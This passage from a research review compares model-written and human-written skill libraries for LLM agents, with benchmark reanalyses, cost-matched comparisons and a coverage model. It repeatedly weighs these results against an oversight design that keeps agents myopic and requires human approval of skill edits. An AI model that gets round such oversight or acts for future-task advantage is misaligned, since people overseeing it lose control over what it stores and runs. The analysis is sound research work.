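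Human-written skills added 19.7 pp, CoEvoSkills at most 10.4 and SkillPlumber at most 20.7, each measured against the no-skill score in the same study. R is therefore at least 1.9 for CoEvoSkills and at least 0.95 for SkillPlumber. Settings may differ between the studies, and CoEvoSkills started from different material here than in its original test. Still, the claim that CoEvoSkills beats human authors does not hold with this newer model. The best of these systems roughly matches human authors after up to five revisions on the same task used to score it.

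### One skill for several versions of a task

*SkillLearnBench* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) removes much of the doubt about whether a skill just records the solution to one task. It has 20 tasks, each with two to six versions, for a total of 100 versions. The versions of a task differ in their data, numbers or wording, but the same procedure should solve them all. For example, the versions of a weekly spreadsheet task might use files from different weeks. A model writes its skill from one version, and an agent then uses that skill on every version.

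Zhong and colleagues compared four ways for a model to write the skill:

- One-shot: the model writes it once, with no feedback.
- Self-feedback: the model uses the skill on the task, reviews its own attempt and revises the skill once.
- Teacher feedback: after a failed attempt, the model can ask questions of a simulated expert that has read the human-written skill. The expert gives hints but does not reveal the text.
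- Skill Creator: the model follows Anthropic's procedure for planning, writing and checking a skill.

Six models wrote skills with each method, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 used all of them. The table gives the average success rates, along with the results when Sonnet used skills it had written itself:

| Skill | Average over six writers | Written by Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2% | 10.2% |
| One-shot | 30.4% | 38.8% |
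| Self-feedback | 31.1% | 31.3% |
| Teacher feedback | 27.5% | 34.8% |
| Skill Creator | 27.3% | 19.5% |
| Human-written | 74.5% | 74.5% |

The best model-written skills, which Sonnet wrote in one shot, added 28.7 percentage points, while human-written skills added 64.3, or 2.2 times as much. Human-written skills added 3.1 times as much as those written with self-feedback, the best model-written method on average. On the two tasks in the utilities category, agents did worse with every kind of model-written skill than with none, while human-written skills raised their success rate from 17% to 65%.

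The size of the human lead is partly due to how Zhong and colleagues chose the tasks. They included a task only if the agent failed at least half of the time without a skill and succeeded at least once on every version with the human-written skill. This excluded tasks for which people had written a useless skill, but not those for which models would write one. The people who created the versions also knew all of them, while the models saw only one. These rules make the benchmark good for comparing learning methods but poor for estimating how often people write useful skills.

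With the model-written skills, agents did about as well on the new versions as on the original one, and sometimes slightly better, so the skills did not fail because they were too closely tied to the version their writer had seen. According to Zhong and colleagues, they more often lacked part of the procedure that every version needed. This finding may not hold for MUSE's skills, which came from complete successes that contained more of a particular solution to copy.

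Outside feedback seems to matter more than repeated reflection. In a longer test limited to Sonnet and one category of office tasks, self-feedback helped in the first revision, but accuracy then fell sharply as the model kept rewriting the same material. With hints from the teacher, accuracy rose steadily through the fourth round. In the main test, however, teacher feedback ranked third of the four methods on average, partly because agents used only 60% of the skills it produced.

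For the safety design, the longer test suggests that someone who knows the job could answer an agent's questions and correct its draft, which would take less work than writing every skill.

Lin and colleagues ran their agents on the same benchmark with GPT-5.5:

| Agent | No skills | Human-written skills | Own skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE-Autoskill | 43% | 72% | 48% |
| Codex | 39% | 68% | 40% |
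| Claude Code | 33% | 63% | 37% |

The agents gained 1 to 5 pp from their own skills, which could be due to chance with 100 problems. Human-written skills added 29 or 30 pp. For MUSE-Autoskill, R is 5.8, compared with 2.0 on SkillsBench. Some of this shortfall may again come from problems for which the agent had no skill, since those counted as zero.

The gain from human-written skills was less than half as large as in Zhong and colleagues' test, because GPT-5.5 could already solve far more of the problems without them. A task that one model can't solve without a skill may not require that skill with the next model. Anyone who keeps a fixed library would have to retest with and without each skill whenever the model changes.

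Lin and colleagues also tested the agent's notes on this benchmark. The agent had human-written skills throughout, and in one condition it could carry notes from one version of a task to the next. It solved 64 of the 100 problems on the first attempt with notes and 48 without them. After feedback from the checker, a second attempt raised these totals to 74 with notes and 60 without. The notes gave a sizeable gain even though people supplied the skills, but its exact size is doubtful because the same agent solved 72 problems on a single attempt with human-written skills in the main test.

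### A model trained to manage the library

Maintaining a skill library involves deciding which lessons to save and which old skills to change or delete, as well as writing good skills. *SkillOS* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate model, the curator, to make these decisions, and leaves the agent that carries out the tasks unchanged. After each task, the curator reads a record of what the agent did, along with the agent's own judgement of whether it succeeded, and then adds, changes or deletes skills.

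During training, the agent works through a group of related tasks, starting with an empty library. The curator earns a reward when the agent succeeds on the later tasks in the group, and smaller rewards for making valid edits, writing useful content and keeping the library short. This trains the curator to save what will be useful later, instead of relying on instructions in an ordinary prompt.

The test used ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household jobs such as finding an object, cleaning it and putting it away. A small model, Qwen3-8B, did the jobs. Its success rate over 140 test tasks depended on who managed the library:

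| Who managed the library | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No library | 47.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, without the training | 50.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, without the training | 53.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained as curator | 61.2% |

The trained curator raised the score by 13.3 percentage points and reduced the average number of steps from 21.1 to 18.9. It also did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger model, so managing a library well may take a separate ability that general intelligence does not guarantee. The skills had to work on later tasks, which makes this result less likely than the SkillsBench scores to reflect remembered solutions.

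This comparison had no human-written library, so it gives S − N but not R. If human-written skills were useless, the loss would be the full 13.3 pp for this small model. But ALFWorld has only six types of task, and a person could probably write a useful guide to each in an afternoon. Nobody seems to have tested whether such guides would work as well.

Another system, *EvoSkill v2* (2026), also gives library management to a dedicated agent, which sees several attempts at each training task before it revises the skills. The final test uses the skills from the last round of training. Choosing the round with the best score on validation tasks would have done no better overall, which suggests that selecting by score adds little once the revisions are good.

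Like the safety design, SkillOS separates doing the current task from preparing for later ones, but it gives all the preparation to a model, the curator. Its agent could therefore attend only to the current task. However, training rewards the curator for its effects on future tasks, which is the motive that the safety design is meant to keep out of its agents. To fit that design, a person would have to take over the curator's role.

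## Checking whether a stored library caused the gain

When researchers add a self-growing library to an agent, they usually change other things too. The agent may get more attempts, use more tokens or work from a different prompt, and any of these can raise its score even if it never uses the library. S − N then includes gains that the library didn't cause. Since S − N is the denominator of the retained share, these extra gains lower the share and make human authors look worse than they are.

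### Other causes of a gain, and how to test for them

Other than the library itself, the simplest cause of a gain is extra attempts. Suppose an agent has a one-in-ten chance of solving a problem on each attempt, and a checker can recognise a correct answer. With 3 attempts the agent solves 27% of such problems, and with 15 it solves 79%. An experimenter can rule this out by giving the agent without a library the same number of attempts and the same method of choosing between its answers.

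Even when two systems get the same number of attempts, one may do much more work per attempt, for instance by writing and testing tools in the background. The two systems then need equal budgets in tokens or money, and each budget has to include the tokens or money used to build the library.

Asking the model for a general function may also improve its answer directly, because the model must work out a method before dealing with the particular numbers. The control arm described earlier, in which the harness empties the folder after every task, measures this effect.

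A library can also help when the agent calls nothing in it, because a model that sees a stored solution in its prompt may copy the structure and write its own version. Counting calls misses this benefit. To check for it, the experimenter can search later solutions for stored text, or replace the stored entries with irrelevant ones of the same length, as Huang did using instructions about office supplies.

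### LEGO-Prover's 20,000 lemmas

LEGO-Prover, published in 2024, turns mathematical proofs written in English into formal proofs that the program Isabelle can check. Its library consists of lemmas, small proven results that can serve as steps in larger proofs. Some of its processes work on the problems while others write and revise lemmas in the background. The paper reports that LEGO-Prover solved 50% of the problems in miniF2F, a set of olympiad-level mathematics problems, compared with 39.3% for a baseline without a library.

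Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024), in *Library Learning Doesn't*, searched the released logs of LEGO-Prover's successful proofs. They counted a lemma as reused only if it appeared in at least two proofs, because a lemma that helps with one problem is just part of that solution. They searched first for each lemma's full text and then for its name alone, in case the model had reworded it. LEGO-Prover had learned more than 20,000 lemmas, and 1,233 of them appeared in the prompts for these proofs. Only one appeared word for word in two proofs. Searching by name raised the count to six, and no lemma appeared in three proofs.

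In another test, each problem had its own library, so no lemma could pass between problems. This version solved one fewer problem than the original, but the test covered only 12 problems and two runs.

LEGO-Prover's developers had written that many lemmas were useful mainly as reference examples. Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025), in *LLM Library Learning Fails*, tested this by measuring how much of a lemma's text survived in a proof. An expanded study by Berlot-Attwell, Sesterhenn and colleagues (2026), *Is This LLM Library Learning?*, writes the measure as

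soft use = |LCS(L, P)| / |L|

where L is the lemma, P is the proof and LCS is the longest series of words that appears in both in the same order. If 40 of a lemma's 50 words reappear in order, the score is 0.8.

Many proofs closely followed a lemma, but two proofs almost never followed the same one. At scores of about 0.7 and above, no two proofs did, although 30% to 40% of solved problems still had proofs that closely copied a lemma. One lemma with a score of 0.96 gave a formula for the product (2 + 3)(2² + 3²)(2⁴ + 3⁴) and so on, which is very useful for a problem about that product but for hardly any other.

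### The gain at equal cost

If LEGO-Prover hardly reused its lemmas, something else must have raised its score. The original comparison counted attempts, but Berlot-Attwell and colleagues found that each LEGO-Prover attempt used 6 to 14 times as much computation as an attempt by the baseline, Draft-Sketch-Prove. With GPT-4o, a full run cost about $125, compared with $23 for the baseline.

The 2026 study repeats the comparison with five models, first with equal attempts and then with LEGO-Prover cut to roughly the baseline's budget. These are the shares of problems solved:

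| Model | Baseline without a library | LEGO-Prover, equal attempts | LEGO-Prover, equal budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.1% | 29.3% | 23.8% |
| o3-mini | 19.4% | 27.8% | 15.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 20.8% | 30.6% | 15.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 35.9% | 25.8% | 17.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.2% | 29.0% | 15.7% |

With equal attempts, LEGO-Prover led with four of the five models. With equal budgets, it kept a clear lead only with Llama.

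Cutting LEGO-Prover's attempts could be unfair, because a library may need time to become useful. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues therefore also ran LEGO-Prover at full length and gave the baseline more attempts. The baseline generally did as well or better, though they could not afford a full-length comparison with o3-mini. With Llama, LEGO-Prover again did better, but its lead was less than half the original.

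On the full test set, LEGO-Prover with Llama solved 30.9% of the problems when lemmas were blocked from passing between problems, and 29.0% when they could pass freely. Llama's remaining lead therefore probably came from repeated work on lemmas for the problem at hand. A myopic agent could also do that work, so the safety design would keep this part of the gain.

Some of these numbers are rough. The o3-mini and Qwen tests used a tenth of the problems, and each produced only about 20 successful proofs over three runs. LEGO-Prover also scored far lower with GPT-4o-mini than its developers had reported with GPT-3.5, and rewording the prompts did not explain the gap. The evidence on reuse is stronger because the developers' logs show as little reuse as the new runs do.

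### TroVE and its 15 attempts

TroVE, another system from 2024, writes Python programs to answer mathematics questions. For each question, it writes five programs without the library, five that define a new helper function, and five that can import stored functions, then selects the most common answer. Its reported accuracy on 3,201 competition problems from the MATH dataset was 20%, compared with 12% for a baseline that wrote programs without a library.

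TroVE learned 15 functions in total when Berlot-Attwell and colleagues reran it for *Library Learning Doesn't*. Correct answers reused two of them, is_prime twice and is_perfect_square once. The researchers then removed the option to import stored functions but kept 15 attempts per question. Accuracy rose in three of the four subjects they tested, significantly in two, and fell slightly in geometry.

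Sesterhenn, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues (2025), in *A Compute-Matched Re-Evaluation of TroVE on MATH*, gave the baseline 15 attempts as well:

| System | Attempts per question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, originally reported | probably 1 | 12% |
| TroVE, originally reported | 15 | 20% |
| Baseline, rerun | 15 | 24% |
| TroVE, rerun | 15 | 22% |
| TroVE, rerun with corrected voting | 15 | 25% |

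TroVE's published description calls for a single vote across all 15 answers, but the code first picked a winner within each group of five. Correcting the code improved TroVE's result and put it 1 percentage point ahead, a lead that was not statistically significant.

It is unclear how many attempts the baseline originally had. Sesterhenn and colleagues infer that it had one, because a single attempt scored 14% in their rerun, close to the reported 12%. The 2026 study gives the number as five. In either case, TroVE had at least three times as many.

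Choosing better between answers would have helped far more than the library did. With a selection method that always picked a correct answer when there was one, TroVE would have scored 44% and the baseline 43%.

TroVE still led in some subjects. In precalculus, it scored 20.4% with CodeLlama in the 2026 study, against 15.4% for the baseline with 15 attempts. But TroVE learned only one precalculus function in all the study's runs with two models. Its three kinds of prompt are a more likely cause of the lead than its library, since they led to more varied answers. The prompt that asked for a new function also solved more problems that the other two prompts missed (8%) than the prompt that offered stored functions did (4%).

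### Frequent reuse without a gain

Counting reuse is not enough to show that a library caused a gain either. On TabMWP, a set of mathematics questions about tables, TroVE's correct programs called one cost-adding function 2,716 times. TroVE still scored 40.1% with CodeLlama, compared with 45.4% for the baseline at a similar budget. With Llama, the scores were 57.2% and 64.1%. The functions did simple jobs, such as adding up a column or finding a median, so a model can easily write them again. Mak and colleagues found the same with their office agents' scripts.

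Berlot-Attwell and colleagues found a similar result for AgentOptimizer, which builds a library of Python functions from practice questions. AgentOptimizer produced more substantial functions than TroVE and used them on test questions. But with GPT-4o it solved 64.2% of the geometry problems, while an agent with only a Python interpreter solved 66.3%. AgentOptimizer also cost almost nine times as much, including the practice stage.

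Some stored functions were wrong. A sample of three from TroVE's libraries included is_cube, which tests whether a number equals its own cube and so would reject cubes such as 8 and 27. A human reviewer could easily have caught this error, but TroVE used automatic rules to decide which functions to keep.

### What still applies to current models

The LEGO-Prover and TroVE teams do not seem to have published a reply. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues thank Zhiruo Wang, TroVE's lead developer, in their acknowledgements for talking with them, but that does not mean she agrees with them.

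All these results come from old models. The original LEGO-Prover logs used GPT-3.5, and the MATH re-evaluation used only CodeLlama-7B, a small model from 2023. Even GPT-4o and o3-mini, which the later studies added, are far weaker than the models in the office experiments. A current model might write more general functions but also need them less, so it is hard to predict how the reuse figures would change. Systems should be compared at equal cost whichever model they use.

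Whether a library helps also depends on the problems. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suspect that MATH questions are too varied for a library to help much, and that existing Python packages already cover what the questions have in common. A library has far more chances to be useful in an office that cleans the same spreadsheet every Monday. They stress in the 2026 study that their results do not show that library learning is impossible. They also suspect that models struggle to write general tools and that library-learning systems would do better with human-written libraries, but they did not test this.

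### Reuse within one task

Recent agents do run their own programs repeatedly. In *CUAWright*, Lu, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested a harness that lets an agent operate a computer through typed commands and save scripts in a working folder. They used 105 desktop tasks from the OSWorld 2.0 benchmark. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote 776 scripts or similar files across 89 of the tasks and ran 192 of those files (24.7%) at least twice.

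In one task, the agent had to find medical records from 2024 among the files on a desktop. It wrote a program that combined all the images into one picture so it could check them together instead of opening each one.

Reusing a script within a task differs from building up a library. An agent might write a script for Monday's spreadsheet, get an error, correct the script and run it again. Lu and colleagues' count would include that script, although the agent ran it again only because the first run failed. An agent working on the following Monday's spreadsheet would benefit only if the script was still there and the agent found it, opened it and could apply it to the new file.

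A myopic agent would still rerun scripts within a task, so the safety design would keep the benefit in CUAWright's figure. The design could reduce reuse on later tasks, which Mak and colleagues counted separately in their office study.

Lu and colleagues also told the agent not to change files directly through commands, and its average score fell from 67.9% to 55.5%. This restriction was a much larger handicap than emptying the library, because the agent lost its scripts and also had to edit every document through the application's own menus and controls.

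### A checklist for claims about self-growing libraries

Four questions cover most of these problems:

- Does the agent use stored items on later tasks? The number of tools it creates, or how often it runs them within a task, does not answer this.
- What happens if the harness empties the library before each task? The prompt and everything else should stay the same.
- Does the gain remain when both systems have the same budget, including the cost of building the library?
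- Are the test tasks new to the library? MUSE-Autoskill's main test fails here, because it retested skills on the tasks they came from.

Voyager, the Minecraft agent, is a good example because its developers tested its finished library on four new tasks:

| Check | Evidence for Voyager | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Use on later tasks | The stored skill for smelting iron calls another that makes a furnace | Passes, but on examples rather than a count |
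| Library removed | 11 of 12 successes without it and 12 of 12 with it, using 22% to 47% fewer iterations | Passes for speed, unclear for success |
| Equal computation | The comparison counts iterations, not their cost | Not tested |
| New test tasks | Four tasks it had not attempted, in a new world | Passes |

Berlot-Attwell and colleagues point out that Voyager's evaluation ignores differences in what each round of coding costs. Accounting for those differences could change the result. With the library, every prompt also contains the code of up to five stored skills, so each round probably costs more. AgentOptimizer's library typically raised the cost of answering a question by 17% to 40%, not counting the practice stage.

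If Voyager's library had the same effect, making a diamond pickaxe would still be 26% to 38% cheaper with it. The library saved the fewest iterations on collecting a bucket of lava, which could be 9% cheaper or 9% more expensive with it. Neither estimate includes the cost of building the library. Voyager's library therefore probably helped the agent finish new tasks faster, but the experiment doesn't establish that it made the agent succeed more often or that it saved more than it cost to build.

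## What human authoring costs and what it leaves uncovered

Extra attempts and larger budgets can make a self-written library look better than it is. Benchmarks can do the same for human-written libraries by giving the agent skills that already fit the task. For example, the three skills supplied with a SkillsBench task about river flooding explain how to download the water levels, give the web address of the flood thresholds and include code for counting the days of flooding. An office library would seldom match a new job that closely, and would have nothing for some jobs.

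### When the skills no longer fit

Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, measured how much of the benefit remains as the conditions become more realistic. They collected 34,198 skills from public code repositories and tested agents on 84 SkillsBench tasks, with three attempts per task in each condition. These are the results for Claude Opus 4.6:

| What the agent had | Success rate | Gain over no skills |
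|---|---|---|
| The task's own skills, with an instruction to read them all | 55.4% | 20.0 pp |
| The task's own skills, to open or ignore | 51.2% | 15.8 pp |
| The same skills mixed with distracting ones | 43.5% | 8.1 pp |
| Five skills from its own search of the collection, which included the task's own | 40.1% | 4.7 pp |
| Five skills from its own search, after the researchers had removed the task's own | 38.4% | 3.0 pp |
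| No skills | 35.4% | |

With 84 tasks, chance could explain the difference between some neighbouring rows, but probably not the fall from 51.2% to 38.4%.

The first losses came largely from skills the agent did not open. When Opus could choose which skills to open, it opened all of the task's own skills in 49% of attempts, and in 31% when distractors were added. Opening skills is not always enough, though. Kimi K2.5 opened at least one skill in 86% of attempts, and it scored about the same whether or not it had to read them all. Newer agents may choose better, since Codex and Gemini CLI opened the human-written skills in at least 90% of attempts in the June edition of SkillsBench.

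Finding the right skills was also difficult. The best search method, which let the agent rephrase its queries and inspect the results, placed 65.5% of the fitting skills in the top five. A single search with the task description found 47.0%.

An office with a few hundred skills could list them all in the agent's catalogue so that the agent doesn't have to search for them. *Scientific Agent Skills* (Kassis, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a library of 163 research skills whose names and descriptions take up 14,246 tokens, or 7% of a 200,000-token context window. To help agents choose between similar skills, 33 of the descriptions name another skill. Kassis and colleagues have not measured how often agents choose correctly.

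The last stage, which leaves out the task's own skills, is the closest to a job that nobody has written skills for. Opus kept 3.0 points of its 15.8-point gain, and that could be due to chance. Kimi scored 2.0 points lower than with no skills, and Qwen3.5-397B scored 0.8 points lower, perhaps because both models put effort into irrelevant instructions.

However, a skill can help without being written for a particular task. *Trace2Skill* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's general spreadsheet skill on 200 tasks from SpreadsheetBench-Verified. The skill raised the success rate of a 122-billion-parameter Qwen model from 27.7% to 48.3%, but lowered that of a 35-billion-parameter one from 19.0% to 9.7%. Even the larger model gained nothing on the stricter score of the full SpreadsheetBench. A general skill can therefore cover many tasks within the kind of work it was written for,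 but people have to test it with the model that will use it.

### Adapting a skill during the task

Liu and colleagues also let agents adapt the skills they had found. The agent tried the task with those skills, judged its own result without seeing the checker, and wrote new skills for that one task. It then restarted the task with the new skills.

When the collection included the fitting skills, this raised Opus's score from 40.1% to 48.2%, recovering most of what Opus had lost by having to search. When the collection lacked them, the score barely changed (from 38.4% to 37.9%), so the practice attempt alone probably didn't produce the gain. Qwen's score also rose when the fitting skills were available, from 26.7% to 30.8%, but Kimi's fell from 33.5% to 26.7%.

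A cheaper method improved each skill in advance, without reference to the task. It raised Opus's score only to 42.0%.

The agents did better on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks for which nobody had written special skills. Opus solved 57.7% without skills, 61.4% with skills it found in the collection and 65.5% after adapting them, a total gain of about seven tasks. Kimi gained 9.6 points and Qwen 4.4. A language model rated how well the retrieved skills covered each task, and Opus's skills averaged 4.0 out of 5, compared with 3.5 on SkillsBench without the fitting skills. Public collections probably contain plenty of material on system administration and programming.

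Some of the gain on Terminal-Bench could come from the practice attempt, because agents without skills did not get one. It is also unclear who wrote the public skills, since models may have drafted many of them.

A myopic agent could adapt skills in this way, and the harness could delete the adapted versions after the task. People would then need to supply the relevant knowledge but not tailor it to every task, although each task would require roughly one extra attempt.

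### What a skill costs to write and maintain

Nobody seems to have published how many hours it takes a person to write a skill from scratch. Jiang and colleagues write that human authorship "scales poorly", because people have to create, test and maintain each skill. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (2026) also describes human-maintained collections as slow to grow.

Yan, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *SkillLens*, timed 20 people as they found a problem in a web-search skill, edited the skill, ran it several times and decided whether to keep the change. The median time was 26 minutes with a tool designed for this work and 32 minutes with tables, raw records and a chatbot, excluding one person in each group who did not finish within 40 minutes. Even with a model's help, a single revision therefore took about half an hour, which was also the minimum time SkillsBench maintainers spent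 reviewing each submission.

Models write skills much faster. Lin and colleagues recorded the median cost of turning an attempt into a skill:

| Agent | Tokens to write a skill | Time to write it | Tokens per later run, without and with the skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE-Autoskill | 364,000 | 156 seconds | 579,000 → 499,000 |
| Codex | 446,000 | 229 seconds | 325,000 → 922,000 |
| Claude Code | 557,000 | 147 seconds | 503,000 → 352,000 |

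Claude Code's skills would repay their tokens after four uses. Codex's would never do so, although they more than halved the time per run.

The nearest figure for cost in money comes from ToolMaker, a system that turns published research code into tools for agents. *LLM Agents Making Agent Tools* (Wölflein, Ferber and colleagues, 2025) reports an average cost of $0.94 per tool, for about 527,000 tokens with GPT-4o. If a reviewer costs $40 an hour, half an hour of reading costs $20, about 20 times as much. Human time is therefore likely to be the main expense even when a model writes the whole tool.

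Skills also need maintenance. Hong (2026), in *From Anatomy to Smells*, compiled good authoring practices from 29 sources and checked real SKILL.md files against them. More than 99% of the files violated at least one practice, and the faults rarely disappeared in later versions, though such faults do not necessarily make a skill less useful.

Zhong and colleagues found more serious problems when they reused human-written skills from SkillsBench. Agents rarely opened some skills and did just as well without them. Other skills covered what agents could already do but missed the hard part of the task, or had descriptions that made them hard to find. Zhong and colleagues had to revise these skills, even though SkillsBench's maintainers had already reviewed them.

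### How much of the work people could cover

Suppose people spend W hours a week on the library, each skill takes h hours over its lifetime, and it serves u tasks before it becomes obsolete. If T tasks arrive each week, the long-run coverage is

coverage = (W / h) × u / T

up to a maximum of 100%.

As a purely hypothetical example, consider an office that gives its agents 500 tasks a week and has one employee who spends 10 hours a week on skills. If each skill takes four hours, including upkeep, the employee produces 2.5 a week. If each serves 100 tasks, a week's writing covers 250 tasks, or half of a week's demand. Other assumptions give very different results:

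| Hours per skill | Tasks served per skill | Long-run coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 | 10% |
| 4 | 100 | 50% |
| 4 | 200 | 100% |
| 1 | 20 | 40% |
| 1 | 100 | 100%, with five hours a week to spare |

How often a skill is reused matters as much as how quickly it can be written. A skill for a spreadsheet that every branch sends each Monday would soon reach 100 uses, but a skill for an annual audit might become obsolete after two.

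The office would also have to wait for this coverage. If each skill lasts a year and its uses are spread evenly over that year, the library reaches about 12% coverage after three months and 50% after a year, when it holds 130 skills. The employee could speed this up by starting with the most common jobs, but later skills would then serve fewer tasks each.

The comparison between human-written and agent-written libraries depends on jobs that recur often enough for an agent to reuse a skill but too rarely for a person to have written one. Jobs that never recur don't affect the comparison, because neither kind of library would help with them.

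### How coverage changes the retained share

Let c_H be the coverage of the human-written library and g_H the average gain on a task it covers, with c_S and g_S for the self-written library. If tasks without a skill score the same as they would with no library, then H − N = c_H × g_H and S − N = c_S × g_S. The retained share is therefore

R = (c_H / c_S) × (g_H / g_S)

Suppose a human-written skill adds 12 percentage points on each task it covers and an agent-written one adds 10. With equal coverage, R would be 1.2. If the human-written skills cover 50% of tasks and the agent-written ones cover 80%, the overall gains are 6 and 8 points, and R falls to 0.75 even though the human-written skills still add more per covered task.

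Most benchmarks provide a human-written skill for every task, so c_H is 100%. In Lin and colleagues' test on SkillsBench, human-written skills added 12.7 points and skills written by the MUSE-Autoskill agent added 6.5, partly because the agent had no skill for 28 of the 75 tasks. If people had written skills for only half of the tasks, chosen at random, the gain from human-written skills would have been about 6.4 points, and R, the ratio of the human gain to the agent gain, would have been about 1 instead of 2.

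An agent's coverage is therefore limited by what it has managed to do, and people's by their working hours.

The formula slightly overstates the benefit of an incomplete library if agents misuse skills meant for other work, as Kimi and Qwen may have done. It also assumes that the agent finds the right skill. For Opus, distractors alone cut the gain from 15.8 points to 8.1, which would halve g_H even with full coverage.

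### Sharing the work with a model

People can cover more tasks if they leave part of each skill to a model. For example, they can specify a tool and write its tests while the model writes the code. ToolMaker comes close to this. For each of 15 tools, most of them medical, people supplied a one-sentence description, a link to the research code and a list of inputs with an example. GPT-4o installed the code, wrote a function, ran it on the example and repaired it until it judged the output correct.

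People also wrote 124 tests, which the model never saw, as an independent check. ToolMaker's 15 tools passed 116 of them, and 12 of the tools passed all of their tests. OpenHands, a general coding agent given the same job, produced three correct tools. One of ToolMaker's three failures came from a protein sequence with a masked position. The human-written example had no masked position, and when Wölflein and colleagues added one, the new tool passed.

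In this arrangement, people decide what the tool is for and what counts as correct. They don't necessarily read the code, so a harmful action that the tests don't cover could go unnoticed. The cost of $0.94 per tool excludes the time people spent on the descriptions and tests. Wölflein and colleagues caution that passing the tests doesn't guarantee correct results on every input, and that clinical use would need further checks by experts.

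For written instructions, *Authoring Agent Skills* (2026) similarly recommends turning the agent's failures into test cases before writing the skill. The author then drafts it with one model session and tests it in a fresh one.

A person can also write the first version and let a model improve it. In Trace2Skill, the agent attempts 200 practice tasks, and models study the successes and failures and merge their proposed edits into one revision. Ni and colleagues tested the results on 200 other spreadsheet tasks with the larger Qwen model, which scored 27.7% without a skill:

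| Author of the first version | Before revision | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 48.3% | 69.8% |
| Model | 26.2% | 40.2% |

On this test, a skill written by a human and revised by the model did much better than a skill produced by either alone. The human-written skill added 20.7 percentage points before revision and 42.2 after the model revised it. A skill that the model both wrote and revised added 12.5 points, or 21.3 when the model learned only from failures. On a separate set of questions about tables, however, the best skill that began as a model's draft scored 81.4%, compared with 79.2% for the revised human-written one.

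Trace2Skill applies its edits automatically. Under the safety design, a person would have to accept the edits first, but would read one merged revision instead of a separate edit for every attempt.

In the third option, the model first writes a draft as its whole task, and a person then edits or approves it. Kassis and colleagues usually work this way, reviewing the text by hand and, when they have the necessary software, testing that the workflow runs. They have not tested whether the resulting library improves agents' scientific work.

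No experiment seems to have scored the same drafts before and after human editing. In *SkillAxe*, Gautam, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2026) had a model diagnose and revise its own skills without human help, which closed between 47% and 67% of the gap to human-written skills on SkillsBench. A human editor would therefore still have room to improve the revised skills, at least where the benchmark's human-written skills fit the task closely.

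*MOTIO* (2026) gives figures for robotics skills that an agent drafts and a person approves. The person requests a skill, and the agent writes a program based on a video of someone doing the job, then tests and revises it in a physics simulator. The person approves the result or asks for changes. For a stapling skill, the requested changes were to press with the palm and withdraw the hands more naturally.

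The 33 approved skills took a median of 97 minutes of agent time and one substantive human request for changes. The median time from request to first approval was 2.8 hours, but that includes breaks and waiting, so people probably spent much less time working. These figures exclude any skills that never reached approval, and there were no human-written programs for comparison.

People who only approve drafts still decide which skills to commission and which to admit. How much protection this gives depends on what they check. In the SkillLens study, several people with the ordinary tools kept a revision because it fixed one case or a few, even though a larger pattern of errors remained. Those with the specialised tool also checked whether other cases had improved or got worse. Yan and colleagues found no evidence that this produced better final skills. Still, an approver who looks only at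 the case that prompted an edit can't tell whether the edit broke anything else.
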